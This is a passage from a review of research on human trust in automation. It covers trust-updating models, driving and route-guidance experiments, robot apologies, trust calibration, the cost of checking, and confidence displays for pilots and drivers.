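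Because trust carries over from one trial to the next, one fault affects several later ratings. Gao and Lee (2006) report in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that a carry-over of 0.5 fitted the earlier data well. At that value, ignoring the delayed fault term, a fault that lowers trust by 4 points still leaves it 2 points lower on the next trial and 1 point lower on the trial after that.

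The equation has separate terms for faults and output, so a fault can reduce trust even if the operator saves the batch. Muir and Moray also found this in *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process*.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray predicted operators' use of automatic control from their trust in it minus their confidence in their own manual control, so an operator who loses some trust in a machine may keep using it.

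Suppose a driver's trust in her navigation system is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. In her home town, her confidence in finding her own way is 0.80, so she ignores the system. In a town she has never visited, her confidence is 0.40, so she follows it. If an error lowers her trust to 0.56, she will still follow the system in the unfamiliar town, because her trust exceeds her confidence there.

Lee (1992) tested the idea in several experiments in the dissertation behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. The equation for automation use included trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control. According to Gao and Lee, it also included how much the operator had used automatic control before. The equation closely fit what operators did, but this doesn't show how well trust alone predicts use, because a driver who used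 lane centring yesterday, for example, will probably use it today whatever she thinks of it.

The operators' biases matched their general attitudes toward automation, which is evidence that dispositional trust still affects use after many trials. Operators also checked a controller more often when they did not trust it.

Gao and Lee turned these findings into a simulation. Their simulated operators prefer automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence, but change mode only when the difference passes a threshold. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched back and forth constantly, whereas the real operators usually spent either all or none of a four-minute trial in automatic mode. A threshold could also explain why trust and use often correlate weakly. A driver may leave lane centring on after her trust has dropped slightly below her self-confidence, because the difference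 is too small to make her switch it off.

The simulation also shows how a first impression can last. At the start of every trial, the simulated operators could see how well the automatic controller was doing, but they could judge their own manual control only by taking over. An initial bias towards manual control made little difference because they soon saw what the controller could do, while a strong initial bias towards automation made a large one because they stayed in automatic mode and never found out how well they could control the plant by hand.

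A driver can judge lane centring only while it is on. Drivers who distrust it at first may leave it off and get no experience that could change their minds, so low initial trust in it should last longer than high initial trust.

Gao and Lee's simulation accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how 24 people used automation in a simulated juice plant. They chose some of its settings to fit the same data, so the percentages do not show how well it would predict the behaviour of new operators.

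### A simple updating rule

A simpler rule is enough to compare trust in a machine with trust in a person. Suppose that trust runs from 0 to 1, and that after each outcome a person moves her trust part of the way towards 1 if the aid was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong:

new trust = old trust + k × (outcome − old trust)

The constant k sets how far trust moves. Gao and Lee's equation for trust has the same form, but it uses the operator's current belief about the machine's capability instead of the outcome.

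A driver starts with trust of 0.95 in her navigation system and 0.60 in her passenger, and k is 0.2 for both. If the system makes an error, her trust in it becomes 0.95 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.95) = 0.76. If her passenger makes the same error, her trust in him becomes 0.60 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.48. She loses more trust in the system (0.19) than in her passenger (0.12) but still trusts the system more. Further errors by both would not change the order, because each error removes a fifth of the remaining trust.

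A single error would bring her trust in the system below her passenger's 0.48 only if k were about 0.5 for the system and still 0.2 for him. The claim that people judge machines more harshly means that k is higher for machines. A larger fall in trust does not establish this, because a higher starting point produces a larger fall even when k is the same. Experimenters have to measure trust in both aids before and after the same error, and show that trust in the machine falls by a larger proportion.

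Differences in how quickly trust recovers can be misleading too. With k still at 0.2, the passenger needs only two correct directions to pass his original trust level of 0.60, while the system needs seven to get back to about 0.95. The driver is applying the same rule to both, though the system's slower recovery may look like bias against it.

In one driving-simulator experiment, twenty people drove through a suburb, following directions either from a person on a mobile phone or from an automated display. The directions were right 100, 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Before driving, participants expected to trust the automated aid more. Trust in both aids declined as accuracy fell. The decline tended to be steeper for the automated aid, but the difference was not statistically significant.

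The rule produces this pattern when k is the same for both aids. However, the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference in k. In an online experiment, Rieger and colleagues found that people were equally forgiving of an AI, an expert and a novice. This is stronger evidence for a common k, though the experiment did not involve driving.

### Whether failures count for more than successes

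Yang and colleagues measured trust after every use of an aid. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried to recognise which of two pictures they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, saw an image-recognition aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

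Trust rose after the aid succeeded and fell by more after it failed. This agrees with Lee and Moray's results, and with an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which trust dropped sharply after one or two failures among about 20 successes.

People who already trust an aid will lose trust faster than they gain it, even if they give failures and successes equal weight. At a trust level of 0.80, the updating rule with k at 0.2 adds 0.04 after a success and subtracts 0.16 after a failure, because trust has further to fall than to rise. To show that failures carry extra weight, meaning a larger k, researchers would need to compare cases where trust has as far to rise after a success as it has to fall after a failure.

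Some newer models let good and bad performance change trust at different rates. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes doing this by switching between linear equations, and the rates can also differ from person to person.

Yang and colleagues found that a wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. It may also have reduced trust more when the participant had been right on their own, though the evidence for this was weaker. A correct recommendation increased trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture.

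If drivers respond similarly, a wrong arrow will reduce a driver's trust in a navigation system more when it sends her into a dead end than when she notices the mistake and ignores it. A correct arrow will increase her trust more at a junction where she was about to go wrong. Two drivers could then come to trust equally accurate systems differently because one knows the roads better or happened to follow the bad advice. The simple rule omits this difference because it depends only on whether the aid was right.

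### Errors in route guidance

In the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998), Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz describe an experiment on errors in traffic information for drivers. They recruited 48 people aged 18 to 35 who knew Seattle. Each made four simulated trips, two in Seattle and two in an invented "New City", whose road network was the Seattle network rotated 90 degrees. Each trip had seven stretches of road, and before taking a stretch, drivers had to ask the system whether its traffic was light or heavy.

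Drivers began each trip with a possible bonus of 15 dollars. They lost money for choosing slow roads, and lost half of what remained each time they ran into heavy traffic. The information was always correct on the first two trips. On the last two trips, half the drivers got wrong information for two of the seven stretches (71 per cent accurate), and the other half got wrong information for four of the seven (43 per cent accurate). After each stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

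Trust fell after inaccurate information and rose again after accurate information, but it recovered less in the group with more errors. Drivers still accepted and used the system at 71 per cent accuracy. At 43 per cent, their trust fell below their self-confidence, which suggests they would rather have relied on their own judgement. Kantowitz and colleagues recommended accuracy above 71 per cent. They tested no levels between 43 and 71 per cent, so drivers could begin to give up on a system anywhere in that range.

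Average trust did not differ between the two cities, but average self-confidence was higher in Seattle (77) than in New City (72), and trust fell below self-confidence only in Seattle. Lee and See's summary that errors reduced trust more in the familiar city is therefore slightly misleading. Drivers seem to have needed more from the system in Seattle because they had a better alternative in their own knowledge of the roads.

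Despite that knowledge, drivers lost more of their bonus per trip in Seattle (an average of $10.34) than in New City ($8.67), even when the information was perfectly accurate. They asked the system about as many questions in both places, so they had the information in Seattle but used it less well. Kantowitz and colleagues suggest that drivers relied more on their own ideas of where Seattle's traffic would be.

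Trust was about the same after harmful and harmless errors. It averaged 69 after the system reported light traffic on a congested road (harmful) and 71 after it reported congestion on a clear road (harmless). The difference is in the direction Yang and colleagues' results would suggest, but it was not statistically significant. A false report of congestion may also have annoyed drivers more than the label "harmless" implies, since it could have led them to avoid a good road on an earlier trip.

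*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) describes another route-planning experiment, by de Vries and colleagues, in which 96 people planned routes both by hand and with an automatic planner. The researchers varied the number of errors in both modes and again found that people trusted the planner less when it made many errors. Varying the manual errors matters because people who have just planned several bad routes themselves have less reason to reject a mediocre planner.

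In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants checked the recommendations of a truck-allocation system whose accuracy ranged from 100 to 40 per cent. They trusted the less accurate versions less, but they also checked the recommendations less well when the system made errors, so lower trust did not ensure that they spotted its mistakes. People who reported more experience of path planning and AI algorithms checked less accurately than others.

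Drivers can lose trust in an automated car even when it makes no error. Halvachi and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Mishler and Chen with 122 participants, in which trust fell both after a malfunction and after a request to take over. Drivers may experience such a request as a failure, even though the system is designed to make it when it reaches the limits of its abilities.

### Early and late errors

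If k is constant, recent outcomes matter most and people gradually forget old ones. Yang and colleagues report, however, that a person's trust tends to stabilise over repeated use of the same machine. For that to happen, k would have to shrink with experience, and errors on the first few trips would reduce trust more than the same errors a year later. Researchers have tested this by changing when an aid is unreliable. Interest in the question for drivers dates back to at least 1996, when Fox's *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance* described a planned test of Muir's theory of trust using inaccurate congestion reports.

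In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people judged the dominant colour of an image over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid. The aid's reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent for one group and rose from 50 to 100 per cent for another. Trust fell in the first group, as expected, but it also fell in the second, whose aid was improving. In a further experiment, trust rose when the aid started at 70 per cent reliability and improved to 100 per cent.

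A constant k cannot easily explain why trust fell as the aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent, because it predicts that trust would drop towards 0.50 at first and then rise as correct recommendations accumulated. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to restore once people have used an unreliable system, and advise against introducing automation until it is reliable enough. On this view, a carmaker that releases a poor lane-centring system and improves it through software updates could end up with a good system that early buyers still do not trust.

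In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found a different pattern. They used much the same task, but had participants answer both before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. Among the 80 people whose data they analysed, stated trust hardly changed in either group, whether the aid's reliability rose or fell. Participants nevertheless switched to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse.

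Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. The images were 51 per cent one colour and 49 per cent the other, so people often could not tell who was right when they disagreed with the aid. The updating rule has to use the outcome as the person perceives it. A driver who is often wrong will often disagree with even a perfect navigation system, and may count every disagreement as the system's mistake if they never learn whether the other road was faster.

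Automated driving gives clearer feedback. In *How Can I Trust You*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek used a simulator with Level 3 automation to test 40 people who had little or no experience of automated driving. Participants could watch online videos while the car drove along a motorway, but they remained responsible for safety. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes and rated their trust aloud eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

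Risk alone seemed to have a large effect. On the first drive, it was sunny and the car drove well. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on their driving.

| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
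| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues included the slight swerves to signal danger, but the swerves were also evidence that the automation was driving worse. Trust may therefore have fallen partly because of the poorer driving, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of rain and money.

On the third drive, the car twice swerved right into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either near the start or near the end of the drive. Among drivers who had the early failures, trust dropped immediately, began to rise within ten seconds of the end of the second failure, and eventually recovered fully. Drivers looked at the road more during the failures and went back to their videos afterwards. A period of good driving was enough to restore trust, without any explanation or apology.

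Early failures reduced trust by an average of 31 per cent of its previous level and late failures by 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the updating rule, the loss should be measured as a share of previous trust, because drivers had more trust to lose later in the drive. However, with 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of timing.

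Even the early failures came after half an hour of automated driving on the previous two drives. Ebinger and colleagues told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, but they may still have carried over what they had learned. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a driver would react if a hire car swerved in its first five minutes.

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether early or late failures reduce trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues attribute the conflict to how researchers measured trust. A questionnaire at the end of a session makes late failures look worse because participants have just seen them. Summing trust ratings over the whole session makes early failures look worse because more of the ratings fall in the period when trust is still recovering. Either method could produce a difference even if people reacted to early and late failures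 in the same way.

### Explanations and apologies

Telling people why an automated aid might err can reduce the trust they lose when they see it make errors. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of an army base, with help from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

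In the updating rule, an unexplained error makes k large because anything could be wrong with the machine. A driver who knows that her navigation system confuses two parallel roads can attribute a wrong turn there to that flaw and keep trusting the system on the motorway. However, Dzindolet and colleagues found that an explanation increased the students' trust and reliance even when the aid did not merit them, so a plausible reason for errors can also make people too forgiving.

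Distrust of a reliable automated aid fits the perfect automation schema, but testing the schema also requires comparing the aid with a person who makes the same errors.

Guo's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), made that comparison and also tested an apology. Forty people aged 18 to 27 built block figures over three rounds, following spoken instructions from either a human teammate or a humanlike robot, both using the same script. In the second round, the teammate left out a block and then admitted the mistake. Before the third round, the teammate apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, then gave correct instructions.

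After each round, participants filled in a trust questionnaire about the teammate's benevolence and competence and their own willingness to rely on the teammate.

| Average score | Teammate | After a correct round | After the mistake | After the apology and a correct round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| | Robot | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
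| | Robot | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Competence | Human | 6.3 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| | Robot | 6.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Willingness to rely | Human | 6.1 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| | Robot | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

After the mistake, overall trust fell by 22 per cent for the human and 7 per cent for the robot. Because these falls are measured relative to the starting scores, the human's higher starting score does not explain the difference, which is the opposite of what the schema predicts. But scores for competence, the quality that the mistake called into question, fell by nearly the same amount for both. Participants had also rated the two as about equally competent beforehand, so they did not have the high expectations of the machine that the schema assumes.

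The robot's overall score held up partly because participants thought it was more benevolent after the mistake than before. This may have been because it admitted fault. One participant wrote that the robot "wanted to shoulder the blame". The human teammate had seemed kind from the start and had less to gain by admitting fault.

Willingness to rely followed a different pattern. Participants were much more willing to rely on the human than on the robot at first, equally willing to rely on either after the mistake, and again more willing to rely on the human at the end. People may therefore still be less willing to rely on a robot than on a person who made the same mistake, even after the robot has regained their good opinion.

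Guo concludes that trust in the robot returned to its initial level, while trust in the human fell slightly short. But the shortfall was only about 0.2 points, well within the margin of uncertainty. The scores after the opening round also do not measure initial trust, because participants had already completed one figure successfully with their teammate.

The thesis also cannot show how much the apology affected trust. Every participant heard the apology and then had a round without errors, and the drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator regained their trust after good performance alone. Separating the apology's effect from that of the error-free round would require another group, whose teammate made the same mistake and then gave correct instructions without apologizing.

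## What well-calibrated trust is

Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. A driver whose trust recovers after an error may be right or wrong to trust the system again, depending on how good it is. Lee and See add that trust should distinguish more capable automation from less capable (resolution), and should vary with the system's function and the situation (specificity).

### Lee and See's diagram

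Lee and See draw a diagram with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust in it on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two match. Above the line, the person trusts the automation more than it deserves (overtrust), which can lead to misuse. Below the line, the person trusts it less than it deserves (undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust), which can lead to disuse.

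Resolution is how much a person's trust changes as the automation's capability changes. Suppose three navigation systems are right at 60, 75 and 90 of 100 junctions, and a driver expects them to be right at 73, 75 and 77. Her average expectation is correct, but she barely distinguishes the worst system from the best. Another driver expects 40, 55 and 70, so he judges the differences between the systems correctly but undertrusts all three. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's changed little, so resolution seems to vary from person to person.

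The diagram leaves out specificity because it shows the automation with a single level of capability. With high functional specificity, a driver can trust a car's speed control but distrust its steering. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do, including those caused by surroundings, such as fog. With low temporal specificity, her trust reflects only the system's long-term performance.

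### A worked example

Suppose a driving aid decides when a car should slow down or change lanes. It is right in 90 per cent of cases on the motorway but 60 per cent in roadworks. A driver deciding alone is right in 75 per cent of cases in both places. She meets 80 cases on the motorway and 20 in roadworks.

| What the driver does | Motorway errors | Roadworks errors | Total errors | Total cost if a roadworks error counts as five |
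|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the aid | 8 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| Never relies on it | 20 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Relies on it only on the motorway | 8 | 5 | 13 | 33 |

The aid is right in 72 motorway cases and 12 roadworks cases, or 84 out of 100. A driver who believes it is right 84 per cent of the time is therefore calibrated on average. But if she applies that figure everywhere, she will always rely on the aid, because 84 per cent is higher than her own 75 per cent, and she will make three more errors than she needs to. If a leaflet gave her only the overall figure, she would have this problem before her first drive.

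A second driver thinks the aid is right in 70 per cent of motorway cases and 40 per cent of roadworks cases. He is right about the 30-point difference, but both estimates are 20 points too low, so he never uses the aid and makes 25 errors. In this example, undertrust causes far more errors than a lack of specificity.

A third driver believes the figures are 80 and 50 per cent. She is also wrong about both, but she relies on the aid on the motorway, drives herself through the roadworks and makes only 13 errors. Trust can therefore be quite inaccurate and still lead to the best choices, provided the driver is right about whether the aid is better or worse than she is. She also has to judge her own ability roughly correctly. If she thought she was right 95 per cent of the time, she would never use the aid, however accurately she judged it.

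Errors rarely all do equal harm. The last column of the table assumes that a mistake in roadworks does five times as much harm, perhaps because people are working beside the lane. Always relying on the aid then does more harm than never relying on it, even though the aid is right more often than the driver overall. Specificity also matters more, since the driver who relies on the aid only on the motorway now causes 15 fewer units of harm than one who always relies on it.

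An aid's mistakes may also do more harm than the driver's own, for example if she notices hers sooner. On the motorway she makes two and a half times as many errors as the aid, so she should rely on it there only if one of its errors does less than two and a half times as much harm as one of hers.

### The cost of checking

So far the driver has either relied on the aid or ignored it, but she can also rely on it while watching what it does. Suppose that by watching she corrects half of the aid's errors and never interferes when it is right. She then prevents four errors in 80 cases on the motorway, and four in 20 cases in roadworks. Watching therefore prevents four times as many errors per case in roadworks. It also makes relying on the aid better than ignoring it there, because four errors remain, one fewer than she makes alone.

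In general, a check is worth making if the effort it takes is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, q × (1 − p) × C, where p is the chance that the aid is right, q is the chance that the check catches an error, and C is the harm an error causes. As p approaches 1, checks become less worthwhile, so a driver who rarely checks a very reliable system may be behaving rationally. But a crash can be harmful enough to justify frequent checks even then. If an aid is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a glance catches half its errors, and the harm from an error equals the effort of 10,000 glances, each glance is worth five times the effort it takes. Other road users bear part of the harm from a crash, so the amount of checking that suits the driver may be too little for everyone else.

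Even a driver who checks the display as often as she should will miss some failures. If she glances at it every ten seconds and each fault shows for two seconds, she will miss four faults in five. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, summarises Moray and Inagaki's point from 2000 that operators can miss failures even when their trust is appropriate and they divide their attention optimally. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

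A missed failure therefore does not prove overtrust, in a laboratory or in an accident report. To show overtrust, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked the automation and show that the operator checked less often. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes this approach. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigns penalties for departures from it. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, people with constantly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, though it depends on the penalties in the model. The best pattern of checking in that model was the same at every level of reliability, whereas under the formula above,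 checks become less valuable as reliability rises.

### Whether trust and reliability can be compared

The diagram puts trust and capability on matching scales, but trust has no natural unit. Nobody can say what reliability a trust rating of 5 out of 7 corresponds to. Asking for a percentage does not help, because a driver who says she trusts her car "80 per cent" may mean that she expects it to handle 80 of 100 situations, or just that she feels fairly comfortable. The drivers in the worked example avoid this problem by estimating how often the aid is right, but trust is an attitude rather than a belief of this kind.

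Researchers deal with this in different ways, as Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) show in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, which covers 65 articles. One article compares how much people allocate to an aid with the ideal allocation, and treats trust as calibrated when the difference is zero. Both quantities have the same unit, but the comparison measures reliance rather than trust.

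Another article defines appropriate trust as the share of cases in which people follow the aid when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. That definition judges decisions by their outcomes. The driver who relies on the aid only on the motorway follows it in eight cases where it is wrong, and each would count as inappropriate trust. But she could not tell those eight cases from the other 72, and relying on the aid was the best choice in all 80.

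Resolution and specificity are easier to test than calibration because they do not require measuring trust and the aid's ability in the same unit. A researcher can make an aid more reliable, or take it from the motorway into roadworks, and see whether trust rises or falls as it should. This can show that a driver's trust responds to the aid's ability, but not that she trusts it the right amount.

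Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration also often lacks a fixed standard of capability. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but that does not settle whether she should have followed its recommendation, or whether she should have waited or turned back instead of choosing a path.

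Benk and Sokol conclude that calibration suits decisions with known options and a known correct answer, and that researchers have stretched it to decisions that have neither. Keeping a car in its lane is close to the first kind, since anyone can see whether the car has crossed the line. Choosing a route is less clear-cut, because a navigation system may find the fastest route every time and still be a poor guide for a driver who is afraid of narrow bridges. Her trust in it can be calibrated for speed, but she has to decide separately whether she wants the fastest route.

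### Trust that is right by luck

A driver may trust a lane-centring system because its display looks elegant, and the system may happen to be as good as she thinks. Her trust is appropriate by the definition that Mehrotra and colleagues adopt, because her belief about the system is accurate. But if a software update made the steering worse without changing the display, she would trust the system just as much.

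Some researchers therefore ask for warranted trust, which is trust caused by the aid's trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues, whose definition Mehrotra and colleagues quote, consider trust warranted if changing the system's capability would change the person's trust. Trust based on the elegant display fails this test. As Benk and Sokol note, many experiments apply a similar test when they vary an aid's reliability and see whether people rely on it more or less.

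Researchers have not settled on terms for these ideas. "Calibrated trust" was the most common term in Mehrotra and colleagues' review, appearing in 16 articles, while "warranted trust" appeared in six. One article defines warranted trust as a match between real and perceived capability. Mehrotra and colleagues use "calibrated" only for trust that people have corrected over repeated use. They think trust can be appropriate without being either calibrated in this sense or warranted.

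Whether a driver's trust is warranted or right only by luck doesn't affect the number of errors on a single journey, but it can make a large difference over several years, because systems change and drivers buy new cars. Warranted trust is also harder to achieve before first use, when the driver has not seen the aid perform. Her initial trust can still be warranted if it is based on evidence that depends on the system's ability, such as test results that would have been worse for a worse system. Trust in a car's brand is warranted only to the extent that the firm would lose its reputation if its systems were poor.

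A driver can also be right by luck about when to rely on an aid. If the aid handles roadworks poorly, a driver who takes the wheel there because she enjoys steering makes the same choice as one who knows about the weakness. But the first driver may leave the aid on in roadworks when she is tired.

### Whether people distinguish between aids

Some people do trust with high specificity. The operators in Muir and Moray's milk plant distrusted one component but not the independent ones. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the same skill in air traffic controllers, who learn from their own experience and from colleagues which unusual cases call for checking a tool's output. They use their understanding of how each tool works, compare its output with that of other tools, and are trained never to rely on tools alone. For example,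 a controller who knows that a conflict-prediction tool uses the clearances controllers have issued has reason to check it if an aircraft may not be following its clearance.

Trusting a system more in some situations than in others helps only if the differences in trust match differences in its capability. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reports that test pilots' trust in an autonomous system rose slowly during the cruise, where the system consistently held the flight path more precisely than they did. In one kind of test, the aircraft had to make repeated control movements at different frequencies so that engineers could measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew that the system was capable of finer control. Their trust varied with the manoeuvre, but the system's capability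 gave them no reason to trust it less in this test.

Other studies have found that people merge their opinions of separate aids. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, use adaptive cruise control to explain the difference between component-specific and system-wide trust. If the cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in it, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated systems.

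In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also tracking a moving target. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system. If one aid is always right and the other is right 70 per cent of the time, someone who reasons this way will trust both at about 85 per cent, trusting the first too little and the second too much.

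In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), participants took part in a simulated search of an office building, with advice from two teammates. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's reliability, but the reliability of one also biased how they judged the other. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether they believed the teammates were two people, two similar robots or two different robots. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to accept a human teammate's next recommendation than a robot's, which is further evidence against the claim that people forgive machines less.

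The results may differ because Keller and Rice's participants were busy with a second task, which left less attention for tracking each aid's reliability separately, whereas air traffic controllers have years to learn their tools. It also matters whether the aids are independent. If a car's cruise control fails to detect a lorry and the lane centring uses the same camera, the driver has good reason to trust both less. Losing trust in both is a mistake only when the failure of one function is unrelated to the reliability of the other.

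In a car, that mistake could lead drivers to switch off a good function because of a bad one. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, proposed showing the car's uncertainty about its steering and its speed separately. They found that drivers could most easily rank changes of hue by urgency. In a simulator experiment that showed each function's uncertainty separately, less experienced drivers benefited most when they had to take over, but the extra workload limited the gain.

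### Showing an aid's confidence

A passenger giving directions often shows how sure he is by saying "definitely left" or "left, I think". A machine can show the operator something similar by displaying its confidence in each recommendation.

Pilots need some way to tell an automated aid's good advice from its bad advice. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display.

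McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display as a way to help pilots calibrate their trust. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, where a neural-network decision aid helped them detect and respond to icing. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its judgement.

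The pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The display gave them a reason to follow the aid on one approach and doubt it on the next. The pilots who saw only a single overall figure were in much the same position as the driver who knows only that her aid is right 84 per cent of the time.

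The better estimates of the aid's accuracy are the most direct evidence that the display improved calibration. The reduction in stalls is harder to interpret, because the display gave these pilots more information about the icing as well as about the aid. Low confidence in a diagnosis also indicates that the situation is unclear, and a pilot might use that information whatever she thinks of the system.

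Displaying an aid's confidence can help only if that confidence is accurate and people use it sensibly. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for targets in simulated radar images. An aid reported a target with 75, 50 or 25 per cent confidence, and a target was present in exactly that share of cases. With clear images, the students' answers followed the aid's confidence closely, reporting a target in 77, 52 and 34 per cent of cases.

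High confidence also produced more false alarms. When the aid was 75 per cent confident, students reported a target in 63 per cent of the clear images that contained none, compared with 36 per cent when they had no aid. Some extra false alarms are to be expected even when people use the information well. Someone who cannot see whether a target is present should answer "yes" when the chance is 75 per cent, and will then raise a false alarm every time there is no target. Spain and Bliss instead treat the increase as a drawback of the display, similar to a bias towards automation.

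The students' trust also depended partly on how the aid was described, which is harder to justify. Half of them read that it was an advanced system, and the others read that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid's stated confidence was 50 or 75 per cent, students followed the "advanced" aid more often than the "obsolete" one, although the same confidence meant the same chance of a target under both descriptions.

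### Confidence displays in cars

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a symbol of an uncertain face when the automation was unsure. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also knew more about the system's limits, yet trusted it more. An aid can show uncertainty without losing its user's trust, perhaps because drivers can relax when the symbol is absent. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze and colleagues, describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who saw the car's uncertainty on a seven-bar display spent longer looking away from the road than those without it but took over faster.

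Kunze and colleagues tested whether a more detailed display would make drivers' trust rise and fall with the car's ability. Thirty-four people rode for 20 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while doing a visual search task on a tablet. The simulation used fog, which can interfere with a car's sensors, to vary visibility between about 1,000 and 90 metres. One group saw an animated heartbeat beside the instruments that sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. In the thickest fog, the car asked the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

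All the drivers could see the fog, but trust ratings changed with visibility only among those who had the heartbeat display. These drivers also looked at the road more and worked less on the tablet when the fog was thick. The other drivers changed their behavior little. The researchers had told them that the car could fail, but they apparently did not connect this with the weather, so their trust lacked temporal specificity.

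Both groups took about the same time to respond to the takeover request, but drivers with the display took over more safely. At the closest point they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, and they swerved less sharply. They probably already understood the traffic around them when the request came, since they had answered more questions about it correctly when the simulation paused earlier in the drive.

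Drivers who had the display reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather. Before the takeover request, they spent 12 per cent of their time looking at the heartbeat rather than the road. The experiment included only one failure, which came when the heartbeat was fastest. Drivers might learn to ignore a display that often signalled danger when nothing happened, and one that showed a slow heartbeat before a failure could do harm, as the wrong icing advice did.

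Operators may also not want to judge an aid's confidence when they have little time. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* studied tools for diverting a flight. In its preliminary findings, pilots refused to calibrate their trust during an emergency and demanded a system guaranteed in advance to be trustworthy. They seemed to prefer an AI that unobtrusively pointed out relevant data to one that suggested and ranked places to land.

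## Relying on automation beyond what it can do

Pilots who demand a system guaranteed to be trustworthy want one they don't have to check. But operators often stop checking systems without that guarantee, and may then rely on them for things the systems cannot do. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined overreliance on automation as "misuse" and warned that it can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions.

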